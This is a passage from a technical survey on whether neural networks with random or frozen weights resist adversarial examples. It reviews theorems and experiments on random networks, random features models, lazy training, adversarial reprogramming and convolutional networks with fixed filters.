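| Montanari and Wu | One or more | No upper limit | Almost any | One gradient step |

In every row, the perturbation is about $1/\sqrt{d}$ of the input's length, apart from factors that grow slowly with $d$ or with the required probability of success.

The conditions are much stricter than they look in the table, because the theorems describe what happens as networks become very large. In Bartlett and colleagues' proof, the power of the logarithm is 240 for each hidden layer, and no real network is wide enough to meet that condition. Montanari and Wu's main theorem gives no rate at which the attack's success probability approaches 1. For activation functions of limited slope, their 2022 preprint also gives an explicit bound on the probability of failure, but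 some of its terms shrink only as the inverse fourth root of the dimension or the width, so raising both from 10,000 to 160,000 would only halve those terms.

Experiments suggest that the effect starts at far smaller sizes. Bubeck and colleagues drew 100 random networks for each setting, tried 100 random inputs on each, and looked for the smallest gradient step that reversed the output. With one hidden layer and both input dimension and width above 50, they found such a step every time. Their search allowed steps that are not small compared with an input of 50 entries. But the average step needed stayed about constant as the dimension grew, so it shrank relative to the input's length, as the theory predicts. Networks with up to six hidden layers behaved the same way once they were large enough, and the deeper the network, the larger it had to be.

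### Random networks that do resist

Some random networks have no adversarial examples. Bartlett and colleagues prove that if the depth is at least $d^3$ and the layers are suitably wide, then with probability at least 0.9 the network's output is almost the same for all inputs of length 1, with relative variation at most of order $\sqrt{\log d / d}$. Rescaling an input does not change the sign of the output in these networks, so every input gets the same prediction.

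This happens because each wide random ReLU layer brings inputs closer together in direction. If two inputs to a layer are at an angle $\theta$, the cosine of the angle between their outputs is about

$$\frac{\sin\theta}{\pi} + \left(1 - \frac{\theta}{\pi}\right)\cos\theta.$$

Two inputs at right angles are about 71° apart after one layer, 60° after two and 53° after three. After enough layers the network can hardly distinguish them.

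Montanari and Wu give another example, with the activation function $\max(t - 1, 0)$. If the input is much shorter than $\sqrt{d}$, every hidden unit receives a number well below 1 and outputs zero. A small perturbation leaves all of them at zero, so the output does not change. Both networks resist attack because their outputs do not depend on their inputs, which also makes them useless as classifiers.

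### Convolutional networks

The theorems in the table cover fully connected networks, while many image classifiers are convolutional. Because a convolutional layer reuses its filters at every position, it has far less randomness than a fully connected layer of the same size.

*Existence of Adversarial Examples for Random Convolutional Networks via Isoperimetric Inequalities* (Daniely, 2025) uses a symmetry argument. The input has $n$ positions with $c$ channels each, such as the three colour values at each pixel of an image. Applying the same rotation to the channel values at every position has the same effect as rotating the first layer's weights, and random weights are as likely as any rotated version of them. Testing a random network on one input is therefore like testing a fixed network on a randomly rotated copy of that input.

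Suppose the activation function is odd, meaning that $\phi(-t) = -\phi(t)$. Reversing the sign of the input then reverses the sign of the output. If $c$ is even, reversing the sign is itself a rotation, and the network gives a positive output on half of the rotated copies and a negative one on the other half. An isoperimetric inequality, which limits how small the boundary of a large set can be, implies that when $c$ is large almost every copy lies close to both halves. With probability at least $1 - 2e^{-\tau^2/32}$, the output is zero or changes sign within a distance of

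$$\frac{\tau}{\sqrt{c - 2}}\,\|x\|,$$

and for typical inputs the distance is shorter still. Only the first layer has to be random and convolutional. The later layers can have any width and depth, provided that they are independent of the first layer and also have odd activation functions. A second theorem covers ReLU networks of fixed depth.

Daniely's proof shows that adversarial examples exist but doesn't give a way to find them. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (Daniely and Mehalel, February 2026) proves that a single gradient step finds one with probability at least 0.95. For inputs $x$ whose entries are mostly not close to zero, the step has length of order $\|x\|/\sqrt{nc}$, where $nc$ is the number of entries. This length matches the fully connected case and is essentially the shortest possible.

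Daniely and Mehalel's proof follows the same three steps as for fully connected networks, but adds a bound on how much a random convolutional layer can stretch its input. A Fourier decomposition splits the layer into blocks, one for each frequency, and each block is small enough for standard results on random matrices to apply. The theorem requires a fixed depth and a smooth activation function. This excludes the ReLU, although they conjecture that similar ideas would cover it.

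Neither convolutional result applies to an ordinary classifier of colour images. With three or four channels and a 90% probability, Daniely's bound exceeds the length of the input, so it guarantees nothing. Daniely and Mehalel's result requires the number of channels to exceed a multiple of the logarithm of the number of positions and to grow little from layer to layer, but image networks usually start with three channels and soon widen to dozens.

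### "Robustness guarantees" for random networks

*Adversarial Robustness Guarantees for Random Deep Neural Networks*, by De Palma, Kiani and Lloyd, has a title that seems to contradict all of this. The paper proves that random networks with very wide layers are unlikely to have adversarial examples within about $1/\sqrt{d}$ times the input's norm, where $d$ is the input dimension, ignoring logarithmic factors. The result holds for every $L_p$ norm and covers fully connected and convolutional layers, pooling and skip connections.

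The guarantee is consistent with the attack theorems because it gives a lower bound on the distance to the nearest sign change, while they give an upper bound. Both bounds are of order $\|x\|/\sqrt{d}$, so the nearest sign change is typically at about that distance. The guarantee is weak relative to the size of the input, and it weakens as the dimension grows. Ignoring constants, the distance is about 1% of the input's norm for 10,000 entries and 0.1% for a million.

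De Palma and colleagues also prove a much stronger guarantee for a direction fixed before the weights are drawn. For every $d$, the output of a fully connected network has at least a 90% probability of keeping its sign while the input moves by 6% of its length in that direction.

For the linear function, a direction fixed in advance is almost at right angles to the random gradient, and the overlap between them is typically about $1/\sqrt{d}$. For an input with 10,000 entries, a perturbation of length 3 shifts the output by about 0.03 in such a direction, compared with 3 along the gradient. The guarantee therefore protects against random noise, or against an attacker who must choose a direction without knowing the weights, but not against a white-box attacker, who can read the weights first. Bubeck and colleagues' shared direction $\sum_j a_j w_j$ is consistent with the guarantee because it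 depends on the weights, even though it is the same for every input.

De Palma and colleagues tested the predicted $1/\sqrt{d}$ scaling on untrained residual networks, which are convolutional networks in which some connections skip layers. For each input size, they attacked 200 random networks on ten random three-channel images each. The median distance to an adversarial example followed the prediction closely once the images had about 100 entries or more. This is the best evidence that the vulnerability extends to random networks that the convolutional theorems don't cover.

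They also trained the same architecture to sort MNIST digits into odd and even, and CIFAR-10 images into two groups of five classes. On CIFAR-10, the trained networks' adversarial examples were about a third as far from the original images as the random networks' were. On MNIST test images, training made no significant difference. Training can therefore make a network more vulnerable, as the argument for freezing assumes, but the random networks already had adversarial examples at distances of a similar order of magnitude.

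### Making a random network do another task

Besides reversing a random network's output, an attacker can make the network perform a new task without changing its weights. In this attack, called adversarial reprogramming, the attacker finds a single pattern, called a program, that makes the network perform the new task when combined with each of the task's inputs. Earlier experiments had mostly succeeded on trained networks and failed on untrained ones, which suggested that training made networks vulnerable to this attack.

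Englert and Lazić (2022), in *Adversarial Reprogramming Revisited*, prove that networks with random weights can be adversarially reprogrammed to do a new task. The theorem covers ReLU networks with one hidden layer no wider than the input. The task is to distinguish two opposite corners of a high-dimensional cube, $\varphi$ and $-\varphi$, after random noise has flipped many of the coordinates.

For this task, a hidden unit with weights $w_j$ and output weight $a_j$ is helpful if $a_j\, w_j \cdot \varphi$ is positive, because it then pushes the output towards the right answer whenever it is more active than usual. Otherwise it is unhelpful. In a random network the two groups roughly cancel. The attacker wants a program $p$ for which $w_j \cdot p$ is zero for every helpful unit and a fixed negative number for every unhelpful one. This gives one linear equation per hidden unit, and the equations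 almost certainly have a solution because there are at least as many input entries as units. Adding $p$ to the input then works like adding a bias that weakens only the unhelpful units. For large enough inputs, and tasks that are not too hard, the expected accuracy can be made arbitrarily close to 100%.

Englert and Lazić also reprogrammed six untrained image architectures to recognise MNIST digits. The networks' batch normalisation layers rescale signals using a stored mean and variance, but with the default values of 0 and 1 they do nothing in an untrained network. Englert and Lazić set new values by passing 50 images of random noise through each network, then kept the whole network fixed. They optimised a program on the 60,000 training digits and blended it with each test digit, giving the digit a weight of 4.6%. Average accuracy over five trials was between 88.8% and 91.8% for five of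 the architectures and 72.0% for ResNet-152V2.

These programs are too large to count as small perturbations. In the theorem the program is likely to be about as long as an ordinary input, and in the experiments it makes up more than 95% of the image. For most of the architectures it contains about 150,000 adjustable numbers, so everything specific to digits was learned in the program. Still, the results show that fixed random weights leave an attacker much to exploit.

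In one setting, training removes this weakness. Englert and Lazić consider networks trained indefinitely on data in which examples of the same class point in broadly similar directions and examples of opposite classes do not. Each hidden unit then converges to one of two directions or to zero. If the attacker must decide in advance which output stands for which new class, no program does much better than guessing for about half of all choices of $\varphi$.

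### Random weights without a task

Given these results, leaving weights untrained does not by itself make a network safe. The theorems do not show that a useful network with frozen random weights must be easy to fool, because they cover only networks that have had no training at all.

The theorems also depend on the output weights being independent of the hidden weights. This independence makes the hidden units' contributions mostly cancel, so the output is small enough for a short step to reverse its sign. Training the output layer removes the independence, because the new output weights depend on the features that the frozen layers compute. If training makes the contributions agree on real data, the output could grow faster than the gradient, and the attacker would need a larger perturbation. Daniely's theorem has the same limit, since it allows almost anything after the random first layer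 except layers fitted to that layer's outputs.

De Palma and colleagues extend their guarantee to networks fitted to data by Bayesian inference, but only by assuming that the correct labels come from a random network of the same kind. Proofs for trained networks need other methods, although *Adversarial Robustness is at Odds with Lazy Training* extends the single-step attack to networks whose weights stay close to their random starting values.

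## Fixed random hidden layers with a trained output layer

The simplest way to make a random network useful is to freeze its hidden weights and train only the output layer. The theorems on untrained networks do not cover these partly trained networks. Several proofs show that they can still be very sensitive to small perturbations, but in recent experiments on simple images, some resisted attack better than ordinary networks.

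### Fitting the output layer

A random features model with one hidden layer of $m$ units computes

$$f(x) = \sum_{j=1}^{m} a_j\, \phi(w_j \cdot x) = a^\top \phi(Wx).$$

The hidden weight vectors $w_j$, the rows of $W$, keep their random initial values, and training changes only the output weights $a_j$. With two classes labelled $+1$ and $-1$, the prediction is the sign of $f(x)$. With more classes, each class has its own output weights on the same hidden layer.

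Because $f$ is linear in $a$, training can be an ordinary least-squares problem. Let $\Phi$ be the matrix whose $i$-th row holds the hidden layer's outputs for training example $i$, and let $y$ hold the $N$ labels. Least squares chooses $a$ to minimise $\|\Phi a - y\|^2$. If the network has more hidden units than training examples, many choices of $a$ usually fit the labels exactly, and the shortest of them is

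$$a = \Phi^\top (\Phi\Phi^\top)^{-1} y.$$

Gradient descent starting from $a = 0$ converges to the same solution.

An extreme learning machine is nearly the same model. It has random hidden biases as well as random hidden weights, and it computes the output weights in one step as $a = \Phi^{+} y$. Here $\Phi^{+}$ is the Moore–Penrose pseudoinverse, which gives the least-squares solution with the smallest norm, whether or not an exact fit exists. The method's inventors stated that $N$ random hidden units can fit any $N$ distinct examples exactly. *A Critical Analysis of the Theoretical Framework of the Extreme Learning Machine* (Perfilieva, Madrid and colleagues, 2024) identifies errors in the proof. It also constructs 400 data points that a machine with 400 hidden units failed to fit in repeated runs, returning values close to zero. A machine with different settings could fit them, so the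 choice of random distribution affects even accuracy on the training data.

### The input gradient after fitting

Freezing fixes $W$, but the input gradient also contains the output weights, which training sets. By the chain rule,

$$\nabla_x f = \sum_{j=1}^{m} a_j\, \phi'(w_j \cdot x)\, w_j = W^\top D_x\, a,$$

where $D_x$ is the diagonal matrix of the slopes $\phi'(w_j \cdot x)$. For the ReLU, each slope is 0 or 1, so the gradient is never longer than $\|W\|\,\|a\|$, where $\|W\|$ is the largest factor by which $W$ can stretch a vector. Short output weight vectors therefore guarantee a small gradient.

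Long ones do not guarantee a large gradient, because the hidden units' contributions can cancel. Suppose two active ReLU units have the same hidden weights $w$. Output weights of $(1, 1)$ give a gradient of $2w$, while $(1, -1)$ give a gradient of zero, although both pairs have length $\sqrt{2}$. Dohmatob and Bietti (2022), in *On the (Non-)Robustness of Two-Layer Neural Networks in Different Learning Regimes*, express this dependence exactly. For inputs drawn from a standard Gaussian distribution, the average squared length of the gradient is

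$$\mathbb{E}\,\|\nabla_x f\|^2 = a^\top C a, \qquad C_{jk} = (w_j \cdot w_k)\; \mathbb{E}\big[\phi'(w_j \cdot x)\,\phi'(w_k \cdot x)\big].$$

The frozen weights determine $C$, and training chooses $a$.

### What a ridge penalty does

A ridge penalty adds $\lambda \|a\|^2$ to the least-squares loss, which keeps the output weights small. The solution becomes

$$a_\lambda = \Phi^\top (\Phi\Phi^\top + \lambda I)^{-1} y.$$

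The penalty shrinks some weights more than others. The singular value decomposition splits $\Phi$ into independent directions, each with a strength $s$. If the labels have a component $c$ along a direction, fitting it exactly requires a weight of $c/s$, which is large when $s$ is small. The penalty reduces this weight to $cs/(s^2 + \lambda)$.

Suppose two directions have strengths 10 and 0.1, and the labels have a component of 1 along each. Without a penalty, the weights are 0.1 and 10. With $\lambda = 1$, both are about 0.099. The network still fits 99% of the first component but only 1% of the second, and the length of the weight vector falls from 10 to 0.14. The penalty reduces sensitivity without lowering accuracy if the second component was noise, but accuracy falls if that component carried information about the class.

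A very large penalty shrinks all the weights towards zero. Dohmatob and Bietti show that their sensitivity measure falls steadily as $\lambda$ grows, with a limit of zero. They call this a decrease in robustness, but the measure is larger for less robust networks, so the output is becoming more stable. This stability may not make a classifier harder to attack, because once $\lambda$ is much larger than every $s^2$, increasing it further only rescales the output and doesn't change the size of the perturbation an attacker needs.

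The penalty has mattered less in experiments than this theory might suggest. In *Adversarial Robustness of Kernel Machines*, Yadav, Ghosh and colleagues (2026) varied the penalty in kernel classifiers, which score an input by its similarity to each training example. Random features models approximate these classifiers. The penalty had little effect on robust accuracy until it was very large, when robustness improved and clean accuracy fell.

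### A lower limit on sensitivity

Bombari, Kiyani and Mondelli (2023), in *Beyond the Universal Law of Robustness*, study a frozen random hidden layer with an output layer fitted by least squares. They define the sensitivity at $x$ as

$$S(x) = \|x\|\,\|\nabla_x f(x)\|.$$

If the outputs are of order 1, an attacker needs to change the input by roughly $1/S$ of its length to change the output substantially. A robust network's sensitivity should therefore stay bounded as the problem grows. An earlier law for all parametric models implies that this model's sensitivity is at least about $\sqrt{Nd/m}$. That lower bound becomes uninformative once $m$ exceeds $Nd$, so it left open whether a wide enough random layer would be robust.

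Bombari and colleagues prove that extra width does not help. However many hidden units the network has beyond the number needed for an exact fit, its sensitivity is at least of order $N^{1/6}$ with high probability. The argument starts from the fitted output weights, which make the gradient a linear function of the labels:

$$\nabla_x f(x) = A\,y, \qquad A = W^\top D_x\, \Phi^\top (\Phi\Phi^\top)^{-1}.$$

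An exact fit reproduces the random noise in the labels, and this noise alone gives the gradient a length proportional to the size of $A$. When $N$ is at least $d$, $A$ has size of order $\sqrt{d/N}$ or more. Multiplying by the input's length, $\sqrt{d}$, gives a sensitivity of at least order $d/\sqrt{N}$. The theorem requires $N$ to be below $d^{3/2}$, and at that limit the bound is of order $N^{1/6}$. With about as many examples as input entries, the bound is of order $\sqrt{d}$, as high as for an untrained network.

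The theorem's bound is proportional to the label noise, so it is uninformative for noiseless data, and it applies only to exact fits without a ridge penalty. Full MNIST, with 60,000 training images of 784 pixels, has too many examples for the theorem to apply. The activation function must also have a nonzero average slope under a Gaussian distribution, which excludes even functions such as $\phi(t) = t^2$.

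The last condition made a clear difference in experiments. Bombari and colleagues fitted random features to Gaussian data with 1,000 input entries and to pairs of classes from MNIST and CIFAR-10. On the Gaussian data, sensitivity levelled off as they added hidden units with the activation function tanh, but was much lower and kept falling with $t^2$. The difference between the two functions was similar on the image datasets.

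In *Fundamental tradeoffs between memorization and robustness* (2021), Dohmatob proves a related theorem for infinitely wide networks. If such a network memorises $N$ training examples, each with more than $N$ input entries, its sensitivity is at least of order $\sqrt{N}$, up to logarithmic factors. The result holds for several activation functions, including the ReLU.

### Frozen features compared with trained ones

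Dohmatob and Bietti give the learner unlimited, noise-free examples of a quadratic function, $f_\star(x) = x^\top B x + b_0$, with Gaussian inputs. They compare networks that differ in which weights are trained. They divide each network's test error by the error of always predicting zero, and its average squared gradient by that of $f_\star$.

For a very wide random features model, the relative error tends to $1 - \alpha^2$ and the relative sensitivity to $\alpha^2$. The number $\alpha$, between 0 and 1, measures how well the distribution of the frozen weights matches the function to be learned. Suppose that $f_\star$ is the sum of squares of a quarter of the inputs, shifted to average zero, and that the frozen weights favour no direction. Then $\alpha = 1/2$, and the formulas give these values for very wide networks:

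| Weights that training changes | Relative test error | Relative sensitivity |
|---|---|---|
| Output weights only | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| Hidden weights, in a linear approximation around their initial values | 0 | 1 |
| Hidden weights, without restriction | 0 | 1 |

The frozen network is a quarter as sensitive by this measure, but it has learned only a quarter of the function. If the random weights came from a distribution matched to $B$, the network would learn the whole function and be as sensitive as the others. Here freezing makes the network more robust only because it fits the function less well.

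A frozen hidden layer can also pass on sensitivity from randomly initialised output weights. If gradient descent starts from output weights $a_0$ instead of zero, and the network can fit the data exactly, it ends at

$$a = \Phi^{+} y + (I - \Phi^{+}\Phi)\,a_0.$$

The second term is the part of $a_0$ that has no effect on the training examples, so training never changes it. With 10,000 hidden units and 1,000 examples, training can adjust at most 1,000 of the 10,000 dimensions of $a$. The rest keep their random initial values and contribute to the input gradient at new inputs, unless $a$ is initialized at zero.

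Dohmatob and Bietti find that, with unlimited data, the random initial output weights have no effect if training reaches the optimum. If training stops early, which they model with a ridge penalty on the change in the weights, part of the initial network remains and both test error and sensitivity are higher. They also report that a large random initialisation makes networks with lazily trained hidden weights more sensitive without affecting their test error, and their simulations with 450 inputs agree. This result for lazy training is hard to reconcile with their model. The initial function is $\sum_j z_j (w_j \cdot x)^2$, where the $z_j$ are fixed output weights, and training adds $2\sum_j (w_j \cdot x)(v_j \cdot x)$ with free vectors $v_j$. Setting $v_j = -z_j w_j/2$ cancels the initial function, so training to the exact optimum should leave none of its sensitivity.

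### Hidden weights that barely move

In a very wide network, each hidden weight may need to change only slightly for the network to fit its training data. The hidden layer then stays close to its random starting point even though it isn't frozen, which is called lazy training. In *Adversarial Robustness is at Odds with Lazy Training*, Wang, Mianjy and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, all such networks are vulnerable to adversarial examples.

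Their network has one hidden layer of $m$ ReLU units:

$$f(x) = \frac{1}{\sqrt{m}} \sum_{j=1}^{m} a_j\, \mathrm{ReLU}(w_j \cdot x), \qquad \|x\| = 1.$$

The output weights are $+1$ or $-1$ at random and never change. Each hidden weight vector starts with independent standard Gaussian entries, so its length is about $\sqrt{d}$. Training may move each vector by at most $C_0/\sqrt{m}$, where $C_0$ is a constant. For a permitted failure probability $\gamma$, the width must satisfy

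$$\max\left\{d^{2.4},\; C_3 \log(1/\gamma)\right\} \;\le\; m \;\le\; C_4 \exp(d^{0.24}),$$

where $C_3$ and $C_4$ are also constants. Then, for any given input and with probability at least $1 - \gamma$, a single gradient step of length of order $1/\sqrt{d}$ reverses the prediction of every network within the permitted distance. For any distribution of unit-length inputs, it follows that all these networks have a robust error of at least 0.9 with probability at least $1 - 10\gamma$. The budget is again of order $1/\sqrt{d}$, apart from logarithmic factors. Adversarial training cannot help if it keeps the weights within that distance, because the theorem covers every network there, however training found it.

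The proof extends the scaling argument for random networks. The permitted movement changes the output by at most a constant and switches only about $\sqrt{m}$ of the $m$ hidden units on or off, too few to cancel an input gradient of order $\sqrt{d}$.

Practical networks are far from meeting the width condition. For the 784 pixels of an MNIST image, $d^{2.4}$ is almost nine million, while $\exp(d^{0.24})$ is about 140. If $C_4$ is 1, no width satisfies both limits unless the input has at least about three million entries. The experiments therefore matter more than usual, because they test the predicted behaviour at realistic sizes.

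Wang and colleagues trained networks to distinguish handwritten 0s from 1s, using 12,665 training images and 2,115 test images shrunk to between 25 and 784 pixels. The networks had 1,000 to 100,000 hidden units, and all had test errors below 1%. As the theorem predicts, the smallest successful gradient step shrank roughly as $1/\sqrt{d}$ relative to the input. When the researchers let the hidden weights move further, by raising $C_0$ from 10 to as much as 40, the attacker needed a larger perturbation.

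They then combined adversarial training with a fixed limit $V$ on how far each hidden weight vector could move, and attacked the trained networks with PGD. With $m = 1{,}000$ hidden units and $V = 0.316$, robust accuracy fell sharply to zero once the perturbation was longer than about $5/\sqrt{d}$. With $d = 784$ pixels and a perturbation of length 0.2, adversarial training worked on this easy task only when $V$ was above about $25/\sqrt{m}$. Just above that value, the networks withstood every PGD attack, while below it robust accuracy quickly dropped to zero. For 1,000 hidden units, the threshold is about 0.79, or less than 3% of a weight vector's initial length.

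The theorem assumes that the output weights stay random, so it does not directly cover random features models, which train them. A frozen hidden layer satisfies the theorem's limit on weight movement because its weights do not move, but fitting the output layer breaks the independence the proof relies on. Bombari and colleagues' theorem covers fitted output weights under different conditions, and Allen-Zhu and Li's result on neural tangent kernels covers another linear fit to random features.

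Bombari and colleagues also prove that some lazily trained networks are robust. Their hidden units come in pairs with identical initial weights and opposite output weights, so the network initially outputs zero for every input and starts with no random gradient. They also use an even activation function. If the network has enough hidden units relative to training examples, its sensitivity then stays bounded. This does not show that training the hidden layer is safer than freezing it, since their negative theorem for frozen features does not cover even activation functions. In their experiments, changing tanh to $t^2$ reduced sensitivity whichever layer they trained.

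### Adversarial training of the output layer

A developer can also apply adversarial training to the output weights alone. Hassani and Javanmard (2022), in *The curse of overparametrization in adversarial training*, analyse this for a network whose activation function is a ReLU shifted to average zero. The labels follow a linear function of Gaussian inputs plus noise, $y = \beta \cdot x + \xi$, with $\|\beta\| = 1$. For large networks, they show that the worst error an attacker can cause with an $L_2$ budget of $\varepsilon$ is approximately

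$$|y - f(x)| + \varepsilon\,\|W^\top D_x\, a\|.$$

The second term is $\varepsilon$ times the length of the input gradient. Adversarial training minimises the average square of this sum, so it penalises the gradient's length directly, whereas a ridge penalty acts on the length of $a$. Adversarial training can still only recombine the frozen features.

Hassani and Javanmard derive the exact expected squared error under attack as $m$, $N$ and $d$ grow in proportion. Without an attacker, the error is lowest for an infinitely wide network. With three examples per input dimension, no label noise and an attack budget of up to 0.5, the error is lowest at a finite width with more hidden units than examples, and rises as the network gets wider than that. With more examples per dimension, the best network can have fewer hidden units than examples. Simulations with $d = 100$ and $N = 300$ closely match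 the formula.

At budgets of 1 or more, adversarial training does worse at every width than always predicting zero. The attack is so strong that this comparison provides little information about random features. With a noise variance of 0.5 and a budget of 1, even the true function $\beta \cdot x$ has an expected squared error of about 2.6 under attack, against 1.5 for always predicting zero. But training could have set the output weights to zero, so doing worse than that on new data is overfitting.

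### Attacks on random features trained on images

Kammonen, Liang and colleagues (2024), in *Comparing Spectral Bias and Robustness for Two-Layer Neural Networks*, compared stochastic gradient descent, which trained both layers, with adaptive random Fourier features. They split MNIST's 70,000 images into training, validation and test sets in the ratio 7:2:1. For each method, they trained ten networks, one per digit, each with 1,024 hidden units and a cosine activation function. Both sets of networks reached the same accuracy on clean images.

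The attack added Gaussian noise to the test images. The random features networks lost accuracy more slowly when the noise affected 50 randomly chosen pixels, but faster when it affected all 784. They did better again when Kammonen and colleagues used noisy validation images to decide when to stop training. The results on CIFAR-10 followed the same pattern. The researchers plot accuracy at each noise level without stating the values.

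This experiment provides little evidence about freezing as a defence, because the noise was random rather than chosen by an attacker and the hidden weights were not frozen. The adaptive method resamples the hidden weights throughout training with a Metropolis algorithm, which proposes random changes and accepts or rejects them so that the weights come to suit the data. It refits the output weights by least squares.

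Yadav and colleagues ran a much stronger test. They trained output layers on 10,000 to 60,000 frozen random features for three datasets the size of MNIST: Fashion-MNIST (clothing), KMNIST (Japanese characters) and QMNIST (digits). They attacked the networks with 100-step PGD, AutoAttack's cross-entropy attack, and SPSA, a black-box attack that estimates gradients from the network's outputs.

The results depended on the distribution of the frozen weights. With Gaussian weights, robust accuracy was low with few features and rose steadily as the number grew. With enough features, these networks were in many cases more robust than ordinarily trained fully connected networks and LeNet, a small convolutional network. SPSA was consistently less effective than the white-box attacks, so there was no sign of obfuscated gradients. With weights from the Cauchy distribution, which produces occasional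 very large values, robust accuracy looked high under white-box attacks because the gradients were misleading, but SPSA reduced it substantially.

Yadav and colleagues say their results call into question the practical validity of Hassani and Javanmard's finding that too many features hurt robustness. The results do not directly contradict that finding, because Hassani and Javanmard analyse adversarial training for regression, while Yadav and colleagues trained classifiers on clean images. Still, the trends are opposite at similar ratios of training examples to input dimensions. With 100 examples per input dimension and a weak attacker, Hassani and Javanmard's formula can give an error that rises with width over the whole range. On Fashion-MNIST, which has about 77 training images per pixel, the Gaussian networks became more robust as features were added.

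The Gaussian result is the best evidence so far that a frozen random layer can accompany real robustness, but it has limits. Yadav and colleagues chose each model for its clean accuracy and did not match accuracies between models. They ran only one of AutoAttack's four attacks. Their main results are for simple greyscale images, with only limited experiments on CIFAR-10 and photographs of house numbers.

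Yadav and colleagues' tests of kernel classifiers, which random features models approach as the number of features grows, also suggest that the fitting method matters a great deal. On KMNIST with an $L_\infty$ budget of 40/255, a Gaussian kernel classifier kept 73.4% accuracy when trained with the logistic loss and 12.5% when trained with the squared loss. They tuned the two classifiers separately, so the loss may not explain the whole difference. An adversarially trained LeNet kept 28.0%, though its training used a budget of only 16/255.

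Some results support the idea that learning features creates vulnerability. Yadav and colleagues also tested recursive feature machines, which repeatedly adapt a kernel to the data. These kept most of the original kernel's robustness, but further rounds of adaptation reduced it. Among fixed kernels, those with a shorter length scale, which corresponds to larger frozen weights in a Gaussian random features model, were more robust than smoother ones.

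## Convolutional networks with fixed filters

The most direct evidence for freezing comes from convolutional networks in which only part of each layer is frozen. Their small filters keep random or hand-designed values, while training sets the weights that combine the filters' outputs. Some of these networks resisted weak attacks better than fully trained ones. However, several also smooth the image, restrict the shape of the filters or add random noise, and each of these can affect robustness with or without freezing.

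### Spatial mixing and channel mixing

A standard convolution combines neighbouring positions and different channels in a single step. If $x_c$ is the grid of values in input channel $c$, output channel $o$ is

$$y_o = \sum_c K_{o,c} * x_c,$$

where $*$ means applying the small filter $K_{o,c}$ at every position.

A separable convolution does this in two steps. Spatial mixing applies $d$ filters $F_{c,1}, \dots, F_{c,d}$ within each channel. Channel mixing then takes a weighted sum of the results at each pixel:

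$$y_o = \sum_c \sum_{j=1}^{d} A_{o,c,j}\,(F_{c,j} * x_c).$$

A developer can freeze the spatial filters $F$ and train the channel-mixing weights $A$, or do the reverse.

Freezing the spatial filters can restrict the network less than it seems to. With no nonlinear step between them, the two steps are equivalent to a standard convolution with filters $K_{o,c} = \sum_j A_{o,c,j} F_{c,j}$. A three-by-three filter has nine weights, so nine random filters can almost certainly be combined to make any other. With $d = 9$, the layer can therefore compute every standard convolution of that size, a flexibility that a random features model lacks.

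### Random spatial filters

Cazenavette and colleagues tested both kinds of freezing in two types of image classifier. In residual networks (ResNets), they replaced each standard convolution with a separable one with nine spatial filters per channel. The CIFAR-10 versions had 14 to 38 layers. They also tested ConvMixers, a newer design that already uses separable convolutions, with 128 channels and filters eight pixels across. They trained all the ResNets on the same schedule, whichever weights were frozen.

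On clean images, the networks with frozen random spatial filters were nearly as accurate as the fully trained ones, including on ImageNet. Networks with frozen channel mixing were far less accurate. Some spatial mixing was still necessary, since accuracy collapsed when the researchers replaced the random filters with ones that copied each pixel.

Cazenavette and colleagues report that CIFAR-10 ResNets with frozen spatial filters are more robust, but they show the results only in graphs. In an early draft of the paper, the scale for robust accuracy runs from 50% to 65% for FGSM at 1/255 and from 10% to 25% at 4/255, so freezing added at most 15 percentage points in either case.

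Freezing alone does not explain the gain. In a layer with 64 input and 64 output channels, the spatial filters contain 5,184 weights, about 12% of the total, and the channel mixing contains the other 36,864. If random weights were protective in themselves, the networks with frozen channel mixing should therefore have been the most robust. They were less robust than the networks with frozen spatial filters, although their low clean accuracy explains part of the difference.

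The advantage of frozen spatial filters disappeared under adversarial training. This is unsurprising if both kinds of ResNet can compute the same functions, as the count of nine filters suggests. Freezing would then affect which function ordinary training finds, and adversarial training could lead both networks to similar functions.

The attacks were also short and their budgets small, so these results leave open whether the networks have any advantage at the usual 8/255.

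### Combining many random filters

In *The Power of Linear Combinations*, Paul Gavrikov and Janis Keuper found that freezing the spatial filters reduced accuracy much more in some standard architectures than in others. On CIFAR-10, accuracy fell by less than two percentage points in ResNet-50 and three other networks, but by at least 16 points in the rest. The four networks with small losses had a trainable channel-mixing layer after their spatial convolutions, which could combine the random filters into useful ones. Gavrikov and Keuper then varied the number of random filters available to each layer.

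To study this effect separately, they replaced each convolution in a 20-layer ResNet with a larger bank of filters, followed directly by trainable channel mixing. An expansion factor $E$ sets the size of the bank, so a layer with 16 outputs and $E = 128$ has 2,048 filters. At $E = 128$, the network with frozen filters reached 91.89% clean accuracy on CIFAR-10, compared with 91.60% for the original network and 91.39% for the expanded network with trainable filters. On ImageNet, freezing the filters of an 18-layer ResNet cut its accuracy from 72.60% to 37.85%, but with $E = 64$ the frozen version reached 72.46%.

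Robust accuracy against FGSM at 1/255 also rose with $E$, and the frozen networks eventually became more robust than both alternatives. At $E = 16$ and $E = 32$ they were still slightly less robust than the original, fully trained network, so the gain did not come from freezing alone.

Gavrikov and Keuper suggest that random filters act as regularisation by limiting the combined filters a network can learn, which prevents overfitting. They add that this limit disappears only with infinitely many combinations, but counting dimensions gives a much lower number. Each filter in a layer with $c$ input channels has $9c$ weights, so $9c$ random filters are almost certainly enough to build any other. If the layer also has $c$ outputs, $E = 9$ provides that many. At $E = 128$, where the frozen network did best on clean images, the layer can build any combined filter, so any regularisation must come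 from the optimisation process.

One difference in the search is the size of the steps. Let the rows of $F$ be the frozen filters, $A$ the trainable weights and $K = AF$ the combined filters. If $G$ is the gradient of the loss with respect to $K$, a gradient step on $A$ changes the combined filters by

$$\Delta K = -\eta\, G F^\top F,$$

whereas ordinary training changes them by $-\eta G$. With the initial values that Gavrikov and Keuper used, $F^\top F$ at $E = 128$ is roughly 4.7 times the identity matrix in layers with equal numbers of inputs and outputs. The frozen network therefore trains much like the original one, but with steps almost five times as large. Gavrikov and Keuper used the same nominal learning rate for all these networks, so some of the difference could come from step size.

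They also looked for an explanation in the filters. Their earlier study, *Adversarial Robustness through the Lens of Convolutional Filters* (2022), had linked robustness to more varied filter patterns. In the expanded networks, trainable filters tended to collapse into a few patterns, especially in the last layer, while combinations of frozen filters stayed more varied. But variety is only a partial explanation, because at $E = 16$ and $E = 32$ the frozen networks had more varied filters than the original network and were still slightly less robust.

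Practical networks usually have other operations between spatial and channel mixing. When Gavrikov and Keuper added normalisation and a ReLU there, with $E = 64$, the trainable version became more accurate than the frozen one on clean images (94.72% against 93.26%). They did not report robustness for this version.

### Smoothing and the frequency explanation

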